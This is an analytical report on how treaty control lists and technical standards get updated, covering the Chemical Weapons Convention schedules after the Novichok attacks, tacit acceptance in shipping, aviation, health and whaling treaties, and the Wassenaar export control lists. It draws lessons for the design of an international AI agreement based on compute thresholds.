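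The 600 days also exclude the 226 days between the Salisbury attack and the joint proposal, a delay nearly as long as the one the objection caused. The update lag from the attack to the day the new entries applied was 826 days, or about two years and three months. A stricter measure would start much earlier, since Novichoks probably existed before the convention did, but the parties could hardly have listed chemicals whose structures they did not know.

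Changing national laws caused further delay. The OPCW told parties in its guidance that they would have to review their legislation and put the changes into effect under their own constitutional processes. In January 2021, seven months after the new entries took effect internationally, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) published the rule adding them to American regulations. Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives 5 February 2021 as the date of entry into force for Canada. Both countries had sponsored the joint proposal. A silence procedure removes the need for ratification, but governments still have to change the national rules that companies and laboratories usually follow.

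Once the listing was in force, states with relevant facilities had to include the new chemicals in the declarations due by 2 October 2020. The OPCW also added data on some of them to the reference database that inspectors and laboratories use to identify samples. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* describes a 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook with 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states had declared since 1997, including 84 from the new Schedule 1 entries.

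### Delay without a veto

Britain and its allies suspected Russia of the attack, so Russia had a reason to resist a listing that drew attention to it. Russia could have defeated the proposal with one vote under the rule for amendments, but under the silence procedure it could only force a decision by the Conference.

A vote at the Conference was a real possibility. The parties had outvoted Russia in June 2018, and the Council had voted down Russia's package in February 2019. Russia avoided another likely defeat by withdrawing the 14 substances before the Conference met. This is somewhat better evidence than the ozone treaty that a voting rule makes consensus easier.

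Russia also gained something from its objection. Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position after other states accepted its additional chemicals. In February the Council had found no obstacle to listing those chemicals, so the other parties gave up little by accepting them. The listing also did not commit any state to the British account of the attack. The OPCW's official documents generally avoided the word "Novichok", and the Conference's decision mentioned the incident without naming a culprit. A proposal that required Russia to give up something valuable, or to admit responsibility, might well have ended differently.

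Two linked proposals are a small sample. They show that a suspected state can delay a change to the schedules, though under the treaty's voting rule it cannot block one alone. The parties settled the matter by consensus, so nobody knows how Russia would have behaved if the Conference had outvoted it.

### Agents outside the list

In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW analysed samples at Germany's request and found a chemical that was not on the schedules but combined structural features of two of the new entries. Kelle sees this as demonstrating the limits of control by list, since no list will ever be complete and adding an agent after an attack only helps the verification system catch up.

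One answer to this criticism is to make the entries broader. Costanzi (2022), in *Next Steps in Expanding the Chemical Weapons Convention Schedules*, argues that the schedules have lasted well because many entries cover whole families of chemicals, including some that nobody has made yet. The Navalny case is partial evidence for this. One of the two entries that the agent resembled came from the Russian proposal and covers a single chemical. An entry for a whole family might have included the Navalny agent.

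A broad entry may also include chemicals that are not especially dangerous, as Russia argued, and controls on precursors can burden companies that use them for ordinary products. The 2019 decisions added no precursors for the new agents. Costanzi wants the parties to add them while affecting peaceful chemistry as little as possible.

The other answer is that the general-purpose criterion already covers whatever the schedules miss. Using the 2020 agent to poison someone violated the convention whether or not a schedule included it. A later case is a clearer example. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024, and two years later five European governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) says poisoning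 was highly likely to have caused his death. Russia had attributed the death to natural causes, and Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) reports that Russian officials dismissed the finding as "necro-propaganda".

Epibatidine is not on the schedules either. Ricin and saxitoxin are the only biological toxins on Schedule 1 (Costanzi, Crowley and Dando, *The CWC Schedules*, 2023). But the convention applied to epibatidine without any change to the schedules. In its *National Statement of the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2026), the UK Government thanked the Director-General for confirming that the convention covered the toxin, and called on Russia to answer questions submitted under Article IX, which deals with doubts about compliance.

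The criterion closes the legal gap, but it does not replace the schedules in everyday enforcement. It depends on what someone intends to do with a chemical, which a customs officer or factory inspector often cannot tell. States also have no routine duty to declare an unlisted nerve agent as they would a Schedule 1 chemical. Even checking a substance against the schedules can be difficult for people without training in chemistry, because a family entry describes a molecular pattern rather than naming each chemical. Kelle suggests that software could help.

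Neither the criterion nor a longer list makes a state cooperate after an attack. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other parties put four questions to Russia about the 2020 poisoning. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's view, did not address the questions, and 55 parties repeated the request the following month. Listing the agent in a schedule would probably not have changed this, since adding the Salisbury agent to Schedule 1 did not resolve the dispute between Britain and Russia over who was responsible for that attack. In December 2025 a British inquiry concluded that Russia was responsible for Sturgess's death.

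Kelle wants to keep the schedules, which he considers useful for verification, and he relies on the general-purpose criterion as much as his critics would. He recommends that the parties reaffirm the criterion and make clear that it applies to assassinations as well as to war. Costanzi and colleagues also want guidelines on which types and quantities of a chemical fit a permitted purpose. It seems right to use the criterion to determine what is illegal and the schedules to direct inspectors to the chemicals that most need routine attention.

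An AI agreement based only on a compute threshold would have no such fallback for dangerous models below the threshold. Drafters could add a general ban on dangerous systems, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban would be hard to copy. It distinguishes weapons from ordinary chemicals largely by their purpose, and a developer might train a dangerous AI model for an entirely peaceful purpose.

### Updates outside Article XV

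The 2019 decisions remain the only changes to the schedules, and no party appears to have formally proposed another since they took effect. Known gaps include the 2020 agent, precursors for Novichoks and most biological toxins. Governments may expect another long dispute with Russia, or may feel little urgency because the general-purpose criterion applies whether or not a chemical is listed. The deadline for objections can speed up a decision only after a party has made a proposal.

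The parties and the OPCW have made some updates by other means. The convention allows certain toxic chemicals for law enforcement, which raised the question of whether police could spray drugs that act on the brain and spinal cord. The schedules include only one chemical of this kind, a hallucinogen called BZ. In 2021 the Conference adopted a decision that using such chemicals as an aerosol is incompatible with law enforcement purposes. The decision covers the whole class without listing its members.

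The OPCW's reference database is also expanding beyond the schedules. In May 2026, the OPCW reported that an expert group had created three new classifications for unlisted chemicals, including compounds related to those on Schedules 2 and 3, to help add them to the database (OPCW, 2026). With this data, inspectors and laboratories can recognise more substances, but states do not have to declare a chemical just because it is in the database.

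## Automatic acceptance with a right to opt out

Tacit acceptance also counts silence as approval, but a state that objects exempts only itself from the amendment, unless so many states object that the amendment fails. Shipping treaties have used this procedure since the 1970s, and the treaties on aviation, public health and whaling contain variants of it.

### How shipping reversed the default

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, administers the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which sets standards for matters such as fire protection and lifeboats. Under the 1960 version, an amendment entered into force only after two thirds of the parties had accepted it. IMO's guide to its treaties, *Conventions*, lists six rounds of amendments between 1966 and 1973, none of which gained enough acceptances to enter into force.

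An amendment normally needed more acceptances than the convention itself had needed. Many governments had apparently just not got round to accepting the amendments. Opposition was probably not the main obstacle, since governments included all six rounds of amendments in a new version of the convention in 1974. That version also needed ratification and did not enter into force until 1980, so the 1966 changes took fourteen years to take effect.

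The new convention made silence count as acceptance for most of its annex, which contains the technical rules. Article VIII, reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, sets out the procedure. The IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the change, as long as at least a third of all parties are present. Governments then have two years to object, unless the committee sets a different period of at least one year. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' size. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected.

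Parties can block an amendment much more easily in the committee than after it is adopted. If a treaty had 150 parties and only 50 attended and voted, 17 votes against an amendment would block it. If the amendment passed, 51 parties would have to object to defeat it, or fewer if the objectors had very large fleets.

According to the IMO, amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. The 2004 amendments to SOLAS took slightly longer, from 20 May 2004 to 1 July 2006. The old procedure still applies to the convention's articles and to the first chapter of the annex, which contains general provisions.

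A new standard can still affect ships from a state that objects to it. These ships carry certificates showing that they meet the convention's rules, but states that have accepted the amendment need not recognise those certificates on the matter it covers. A shipowner may therefore have to meet the new standard to trade with those states. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year without objecting, and the other parties must continue to recognise its certificates.

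The tonnage test gives extra weight to the countries where shipowners register their vessels. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands account for 46.5 percent of the world's deadweight tonnage, according to an environmental policy officer quoted in ENGINE's *Ambition won't be enough* (2026). Deadweight tonnage measures what ships can carry, while the treaty measures their size, so the three states' share under the treaty would differ somewhat. They would still probably need only one or two more registries to defeat an amendment. The test also prevents a rule from entering into force when most of the world's shipping would be outside it.

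### Aviation, health and whaling

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944. A new one typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption. ICAO's Council, a group of states elected by the full membership, adopts changes by a two-thirds vote. A change fails if a majority of all member states, at least 97 of the 193, disapprove. *ICAO Amendment Process* notes that this has never happened. Under the guide's timetable, an amendment becomes effective about four months after adoption, and states should apply it about four months after that.

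A state that does not follow a standard must notify ICAO of the "difference" between the standard and its own rules. It can do this even if it never disapproved of the amendment. This is more flexible than SOLAS's arrangement, because a government can accept most of a standard and depart from a single detail. It depends on governments reporting departures honestly, since pilots and airlines need to know which rules apply where.

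The Chicago Convention restricts differences from international standards where they would endanger other countries. If an aircraft failed to meet an international airworthiness standard when it was certified, its certificate must list the failures, and the aircraft needs permission to enter any other country. Over the high seas, ICAO's rules on the flight and manoeuvre of aircraft apply without exception. Article 1 recognises each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its own airspace, but no state has that authority over the high seas, where two aircraft following different rules could collide.

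Under the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report outbreaks that might spread across borders, states that reject an adopted amendment cannot block it for the others, however many reject it. The World Health Assembly, in which every member of the World Health Organization (WHO) has a seat, can adopt an amendment by simple majority. Each state then has ten months to reject it or enter a reservation, and the amendment takes effect for the others two months later.

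Governments can also exempt themselves from changes to the International Whaling Commission's rules on catches. These rules are in a schedule to the 1946 whaling convention, and the commission can change them by three quarters of the votes cast. Governments then have 90 days to object. If one does, the others get at least another 90 days to decide whether to object too, so that they don't have to restrict their own whalers while a competitor's continue. The change then binds every government that has not objected.

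| Procedure | Votes needed for adoption | Time to object | What defeats the change for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS, most of the annex | Two thirds of parties present and voting | Normally one to two years | Objections from more than a third of parties, or from parties with half the world's tonnage |
| ICAO standards | Two thirds of the Council | About four months | Disapproval by a majority of member states |
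| Health Regulations | Majority of the Health Assembly | Ten months | Nothing after adoption |
| Whaling schedule | Three quarters of votes cast | 90 days, longer if any state objects | Nothing after adoption |

In July 1982 the whaling commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union, which were among the main whaling countries, objected, as did Peru. The moratorium therefore initially did not bind many of the whalers it was supposed to stop.

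Most of the objectors nevertheless stopped commercial whaling within a few years. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Japan did so later in the decade, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, but it continued to catch whales under the convention's exception for scientific research. The Soviet Union kept its objection but ended commercial whaling in 1987. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and still sets its own quotas. The moratorium has greatly reduced whaling, but partly because of American pressure, since the voting procedure could not bind countries that objected.

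A rule without opt-outs might not have restrained whaling any better, because countries could still leave the International Whaling Commission. Iceland, which had voted against the moratorium on commercial whaling but not formally objected to it, left in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. If Norway had been unable to object, it might well have left too.

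### The 2024 health amendments

After the COVID-19 pandemic, governments revised the Health Regulations twice. The 2022 amendments, which followed a US proposal, shortened the time for rejecting later amendments from 18 months to 10, and the time before they take effect from 24 months to 12. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the change and kept the longer periods, so the parties had different deadlines for rejecting the next set of amendments.

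The Health Assembly adopted the next set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. They created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer countries. They also called for better access to medicines and other health products. The WHO notified governments on 19 September 2024, which gave most of them until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments.

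The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. It had already given notice that it would leave the WHO, but the amendments would have bound it as a party to the regulations if it had stayed silent. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that the amendments threatened American sovereignty over health policy. The WHO replied that the amendments gave it no power to impose lockdowns or other health measures on a country. Italy and a few other states also rejected them.

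The amendments took effect for most parties on 19 September 2025, less than 16 months after adoption. No group of states could have stopped them at that stage, and the American rejection did not delay them. The United States could avoid the changes without leaving the regulations, and the earlier version still required it to report serious outbreaks. The American refusal to join the financing mechanism was a loss for the other parties, but a refusal to report outbreaks would have been far more dangerous for them.

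### The fight over shipping's net-zero framework

The IMO's attempt to regulate greenhouse gases has been a much harder test of tacit acceptance. Its net-zero framework would limit emissions from marine fuels and charge ships that exceed the limits. Negotiators drafted it as an amendment to Annex VI of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, which also uses tacit acceptance. As ENGINE explains, two thirds of the Annex VI parties present and voting must adopt an amendment. It then fails if a third of the 108 parties object within ten months, or if the objectors have half the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later.

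In April 2025 the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16 (UCL, 2025). Approval needed only a simple majority. About 24 other countries took part without voting for or against, and the United States did not attend. The committee scheduled an extraordinary session for October to vote on adopting the text, which would require a two-thirds majority.

At that session the United States asked the committee to use explicit acceptance, the IMO's name for the ordinary route, instead of tacit acceptance. MARPOL allows the committee to choose this for a particular amendment. The framework would then have needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties (72 of the 108), together holding at least half the world's tonnage. Countries other than Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had only about 53.5 percent of the tonnage, so if those three had done nothing,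 almost every other large registry would have had to accept.

The American delegation argued that a slower procedure suited such a divisive proposal, according to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*. Most countries that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance, and Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". Supporters had also set the framework's dates assuming it would enter into force automatically. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, writes in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that some requirements might have applied retroactively if ratification had taken longer.

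The committee never voted on the acceptance procedure. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent, according to *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025), a report by the engine industry association CIMAC. By ENGINE's count, 15 countries that had supported the draft in April voted for the delay, including China and India, and another ten abstained. If the 49 opponents of the delay had all voted to adopt the framework and the 57 supporters had voted against it, adoption would have fallen far short of the required two-thirds majority. But some governments that wanted more time might not have been willing to reject the framework.

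The United States repeated its case for explicit acceptance in a paper of March 2026. It argued that assuming a government's support unless it objected was "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue", as quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission* (2026). This argument has some force, because a charge on emissions, unlike a new lifeboat standard, would raise large sums of money, and many parliaments expect to vote on anything resembling a tax. BIMCO reports that several states had doubted whether MARPOL could include an economic measure, although the IMO's lawyers advised that it could if the parties agreed.

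The opposing argument is that the two-thirds vote and the ten months for objections already protect dissenters. In the Lloyd's List article *What are the procedural options for the Net-Zero Framework?*, the academics Christiaan De Beukelaer and Beatriz Martinez Romera warned that explicit acceptance would create a "zombie" framework, adopted but unlikely ever to enter into force. They also feared that it would set a precedent for other shipping rules. Experience with the 1960 convention supports the first concern. The second is harder to assess, because the committee could in principle reserve explicit acceptance for measures that raise money.

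In spring 2026 the committee agreed to consider changes to the draft and planned to resume the adoption session on 4 December, as IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) records. But when delegates met in London on 30 November, they decided to use 4 December for ordinary negotiations instead. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations had argued the previous week that mandatory payments were outside the scope of Annex VI.

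The meeting ended on 4 December with a three-page outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two important concessions. The outline replaces the framework's two levels of emission targets with a single level that would split into two later, and it would let companies invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into a fund. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that the new rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned. The next talks are in April 2027, and The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) suggests that the adoption session could resume that October.

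The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. He said forcing a vote that damaged unity could make it harder to agree on the detailed rules for applying the framework. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warned that countries might weaken the 2025 agreement to reach consensus. The outline partly supports that warning, though a stricter framework would not have cut emissions either if major registries had defeated it.

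The ten-month period for objections never began in this case, so tacit acceptance itself did not fail. The procedure speeds up what happens after adoption, and opponents blocked the framework before it was adopted. The same committee has continued to work normally on less disputed matters. At its spring meeting it adopted stricter air pollution limits for ships in the North-East Atlantic, according to *IMO MEPC 84*, a summary by DNV, a company that certifies ships.

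The right to opt out was also of little use to the United States. Few of the ships that carry American trade fly the American flag, and MARPOL parties apply an amendment to ships that call at their ports, including ships from states that objected to it. An American objection would therefore have left most of the charge's cost in place. This may help explain why the United States tried to stop the framework for everyone. The Maritime Executive cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US maritime regulator had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from countries that supported it.

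### When an opt-out spoils the rule

In the ten-state example, tacit acceptance left nine states with the new limit of 80 and one with the old limit of 100. Whether the nine should accept that result depends on how much harm the tenth can do to them.

For many technical standards, a country that opts out can do very little harm to the others. If nine countries require better lifeboats, passengers on their ships are safer whatever the tenth does. The tenth bears most of the consequences of opting out, and it may adopt the standard later to make trade easier. An opt-out helps because the nine can go ahead without waiting for the tenth or weakening the standard to win its support.

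Greenhouse gases and whaling are different because total emissions and the total catch matter. If the limits in the example are tonnes of emissions and every state emits as much as it may, the total falls from 1,000 tonnes to 820 instead of 800, so the nine states that accept the cut still achieve 90 percent of the intended reduction. They achieve much less if the objector is the largest emitter or if factories move to the objecting state to avoid the limit. Opt-outs do the most damage when the states using them are those whose behaviour the rule was meant to change, as with whaling.

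With a dangerous technology, a single accident or attack could harm every country. Suppose that ten states are above the limit and each has an independent 2 percent chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 18 percent a year. If nine states comply and their risk falls to zero, the chance falls to 2 percent, so the rule can still greatly reduce the risk with one state outside it. But if companies in the nine states move their dangerous projects to the tenth, the risk could return to about 18 percent even though nine governments comply. Some of the nine might also abandon the limit if they feared that the tenth would gain a military or commercial lead.

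For an AI agreement, which countries opted out would therefore matter more than how many did. An opt-out by a country with no large data centres might be tolerable if other states could stop developers from moving there. If the United States or China opted out of a ban on training certain models, that would probably defeat the ban's purpose. It would be much safer to let either country opt out of a standard form for reporting training runs, as long as it still reported the same information.

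Drafters could copy the tonnage test and let states with half the world's AI computing capacity defeat a change. This would prevent a limit from entering into force without the countries that matter most. But AI computing is so concentrated in the United States that the test might give one government a veto. Drafters could instead follow aviation's high seas rules, allowing opt-outs from most technical provisions but none from the limits on the most dangerous activities. States would then probably demand more control over how those limits are adopted.

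Under the shipping treaties, states discourage opt-outs by enforcing the rule on an objector's ships when they arrive in port. A similar approach would be only partly useful for AI. Other states could refuse to sell chips to an objecting country or to buy services from its developers, which might persuade a government that depends on foreign chips or customers. But a ship has to enter a port to do business there, whereas a dangerous AI model can cause harm abroad without any foreign government letting it in. A country that refused to buy access to the model could still suffer a cyberattack carried out with it.

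## Yearly consensus revision of the Wassenaar control lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their controls on exports of weapons and sensitive technology. Its members revise long technical lists by consensus, normally once a year. This worked reasonably well for more than two decades, but since 2022 Russia has blocked several important additions, and many of the other members have put those items into their own laws.

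### Common lists without a treaty

The Arrangement is based on a political document that its members adopted in 1996. It is not a treaty, and no state had to ratify it. Its members include the United States, Russia, Ukraine, India, Japan and every EU country except Cyprus, but not China. The members maintain two control lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use items, which are civilian goods, software and technology with military uses.

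Each government agrees to require a licence to export a listed item, and then decides under its own law whether to grant one. A listing therefore does not ban exports, and two members that agree on the list can still disagree about a particular sale.

A plenary of all member states makes the decisions. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a security research organisation's profile, notes that the plenary normally meets once a year, usually in December, and that subsidiary bodies prepare its recommendations. For the control lists, the most important of these bodies is the Experts Group, in which technical specialists from member governments examine proposals. Each state gives up very little sovereignty because it approves every change and then enacts it itself.

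### From proposal to law

In April 2005 the United States proposed a new way to measure computer performance, with support from Japan. The plenary agreed to it in December, about eight months later. The members publish new lists almost immediately after a plenary. The 2025 plenary ended on 4 December, and the lists appeared the next day, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025).

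But a company does not need a licence for a newly listed item until its own government changes the law, which often takes longer than the negotiations. The European Commission updates a single list of dual-use items for all 27 EU member states. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) records a draft of the latest update in January 2026 and a revised draft in April. The Commission announced the update on 14 September. The EU's member governments and the European Parliament then had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a software company's guide for exporters, gives 20 November as the date the update took effect, which was 351 days after the plenary.

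Most of the delay comes from preparing the text, and the scrutiny period accounts for only a small part. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives dates for six updates between 2021 and 2025, each of which took nine to thirteen weeks from adoption by the Commission to publication.

The table compares the EU's dates with American and British ones. The American dates come from several rules issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, including *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The British date is the one the government expected in October 2026, when the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026).

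| Plenary decision | National or EU step | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005, new measure of computer performance | In force in the US on 24 April 2006 | Over four months |
| December 2009, higher limit for computers | US report to Congress in February 2011 | About 14 months |
| December 2022, yearly changes | US rule published on 18 October 2023 | About ten months |
| 5 December 2024, yearly changes | In force in the EU on 15 November 2025 | 345 days |
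| 4 December 2025, yearly changes | In force in the EU on 20 November 2026 | 351 days |
| 4 December 2025, yearly changes | Expected in force in the UK in early December 2026 | About a year |

British law is therefore about a year behind the Wassenaar lists. The changes agreed in December 2025 were due to take effect in the month when the plenary was due to agree on the next set.

If governments can introduce proposals only in April, as the United States did in 2005, and the EU takes as long as it did in 2026, EU law would address a problem that arises just before the April meeting after about 19 months, and one that arises just after it after about 31. By comparison, the Novichok listing took 27 months from the Salisbury attack, despite Russia's objection. Even when every member agrees, the yearly calendar and the delay in enactment make Wassenaar's procedure slow.

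### The limit on computer performance

The dual-use list has long included powerful computers, which are useful for designing weapons. It needed a numerical limit to separate these from ordinary computers, much as an AI agreement would need a compute threshold. The export limit applies to a computer's speed, though, not to the total number of calculations it performs.

From 1991 to 2006, governments rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure that predated the Arrangement. The American limit was 260 MTOPS until 1998, when it rose to 2,000. By March 2002 the internationally agreed level was 28,000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as the Commerce Department's export control office was then called. That was more than a hundred times the American limit four years earlier.

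The limit was raised repeatedly because ordinary computers kept catching up with it, and controlling computers that anyone could buy did little for security. But the increases were controversial. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* describes complaints that the US government had not adequately explained to Congress how several of them would affect national security.

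The measure itself also went out of date, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains. The old formula counted calculations on short numbers, a feature manufacturers had added to cheap processors for multimedia. This could make such processors appear up to twice as capable at scientific work as they were. The formula also did not distinguish between systems built from ordinary processors and vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and had more military value. Applying the formula sometimes required manufacturers' confidential data, and even then experts disagreed about the result, according to the Bureau's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006).

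People had suggested alternatives since 1999, but the new measure did not take effect in the United States until 2006. For most of those seven years, no one had made a formal proposal to the Arrangement.

The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion such operations per second after an adjustment for the type of processor. The formula is

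APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

where R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second and W is its weight, 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. A common server processor of 2006 ran at 2.6 billion cycles per second and produced two results per cycle. Its peak rate was 0.0052 trillion operations per second, and its rating was 0.3 × 0.0052, or 0.00156 WT.

The members set the new limit at 0.75 WT. A supercomputer that joined 1,024 of these processors through its maker's own specialised network had a rating of 1.6 WT and needed a licence. But the formula does not add together the ratings of machines joined by standard networks such as Ethernet, so a cluster of a thousand ordinary servers, each with four of the same processors, had the rating of a single server, 0.00624 WT. The cluster was far below the limit even though it had almost four times as many processors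 as the supercomputer.

The members deliberately limited the controls to machines they could realistically restrict, leaving out clusters that buyers could assemble from parts on sale almost everywhere. Chinese clusters of this kind already appeared on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

They had to keep raising the new limit too. The plenary raised it to 1.5 WT in December 2009 and agreed in December 2015 to raise it to 16 WT. The United States enacted the 2015 increase through *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

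| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| Until 1998 | 260 MTOPS |
| 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS |
| By March 2002 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| Agreed December 2005 | 0.75 WT |
| Agreed December 2009 | 1.5 WT |
| Agreed December 2015 | 16 WT |

From 2005 to 2015 the limit rose about twentyfold, doubling roughly every 2.3 years. Governments could anticipate some of this growth. The 2005 plenary set a separate, lower limit of 0.04 WT for computer-related software and technology, based on the chips manufacturers expected to be making at the end of 2007. Drafters of an AI agreement could likewise base a limit on where they expect technology to be when the rule takes effect, or set a schedule of limits. They would still need a way to correct the limits if the projections were wrong.

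The computer limit became too strict as it aged, and companies that lost sales had a reason to complain. An AI compute threshold may instead become too loose as training becomes more efficient, and few companies would complain. Lowering the threshold would also put new restrictions on developers, so it would probably be harder to agree on than an increase that helps exporters.

The choice of measure may matter even more than the threshold. APP ignores calculations with numbers shorter than 64 bits, which made sense in 2005, but developers now train AI models largely with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip that could not handle 64-bit numbers would have an APP of zero, however useful it was for AI. Chipmakers such as AMD (2026) still calculate APP for their server processors, but governments have had to write separate controls for AI chips, including the American chip export thresholds. An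 agreement that fixed one definition of training compute could have the same problem if developers changed how they train models.

Updating a limit is also more error-prone when the number appears in several places. American licensing rules exempted computers rated at 500 MTOPS or less from a special procedure for sensitive computers. The government raised the main limit several times but, by its own account, repeatedly overlooked the exemption's limit. After 1998 the exemption had no effect, because every computer it covered was already below the main limit.

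### The intrusion software controls

In December 2013 the plenary added internet surveillance systems and tools for "intrusion software" to the dual-use list, according to the *Wassenaar Arrangement* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Intrusion software is designed to get past a computer's defences, for example to extract data. The members wanted to restrict the sale of spying tools to repressive governments. The new entries covered equipment and software for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

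Security researchers objected that this wording also covered defensive work. They often have to write code that breaks into a system to prove that a flaw exists. Under a broad reading, a researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed an export licence to send the company the details. A team responding to a cyberattack might have needed one to share its analysis with colleagues abroad, and waiting for it could have left the victims exposed.

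The dispute escalated in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to enact the controls and asked for comments. It received more than 250, most of them critical. In early 2016 the US government decided to renegotiate the entries. The December 2016 plenary did not settle the dispute, but in December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the wording on operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control".

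The members took four years to correct an entry that none of them had meant to apply to defensive research. The United States did not enact the original controls in the meantime, and its version of the corrected ones took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the first agreement. The EU had added the original entries to its list at the end of 2014. Because enactment was left to national law, the United States could avoid a badly worded control, but American and European companies worked under different rules for years.

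### What Russia has blocked

Russia began to veto new entries that other members wanted after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The plenary chairs' public statements do not mention these vetoes or identify the blocked proposals, so the evidence comes mainly from other governments and from the items they later controlled on their own. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), reporting on a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, lists new EU controls on quantum computers, equipment for making and testing chips, advanced computing chips, high-temperature coatings and additive manufacturing machines (industrial 3D printers). It says the EU's update includes technologies that Russia had blocked, but Russia may not have vetoed every item, since the update also contained changes that all members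 had accepted.

Russia has an obvious motive to use its veto, because export controls are meant partly to keep such technology from its armed forces. The veto prevents members from jointly committing to require licences for the same items for all destinations. It does not give Russia access to the technology, because other members can refuse to sell it to Russia even if it is not on the lists.

The members have continued to make less contentious changes despite the deadlock, which some commentators have exaggerated. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), for example, described progress as "effectively stalled". The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) announced new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders used in additive manufacturing. The plenary also clarified entries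 on directed energy weapons, control systems for submersible vehicles and a type of material used to make semiconductors.

In December 2025 the members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed from the lists certain temperature sensors and underwater lighting and vision systems that no longer had military significance. The statement mentions no wholly new controls. The Arrangement can still maintain its lists, but it has had great difficulty adding the technologies many members now consider most important.

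### Going round the veto

Governments could act without the Arrangement because national law had always governed export licensing. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists covering some emerging technologies, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other items, and dropped the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls. The exemption gave other governments an incentive to match the American list.

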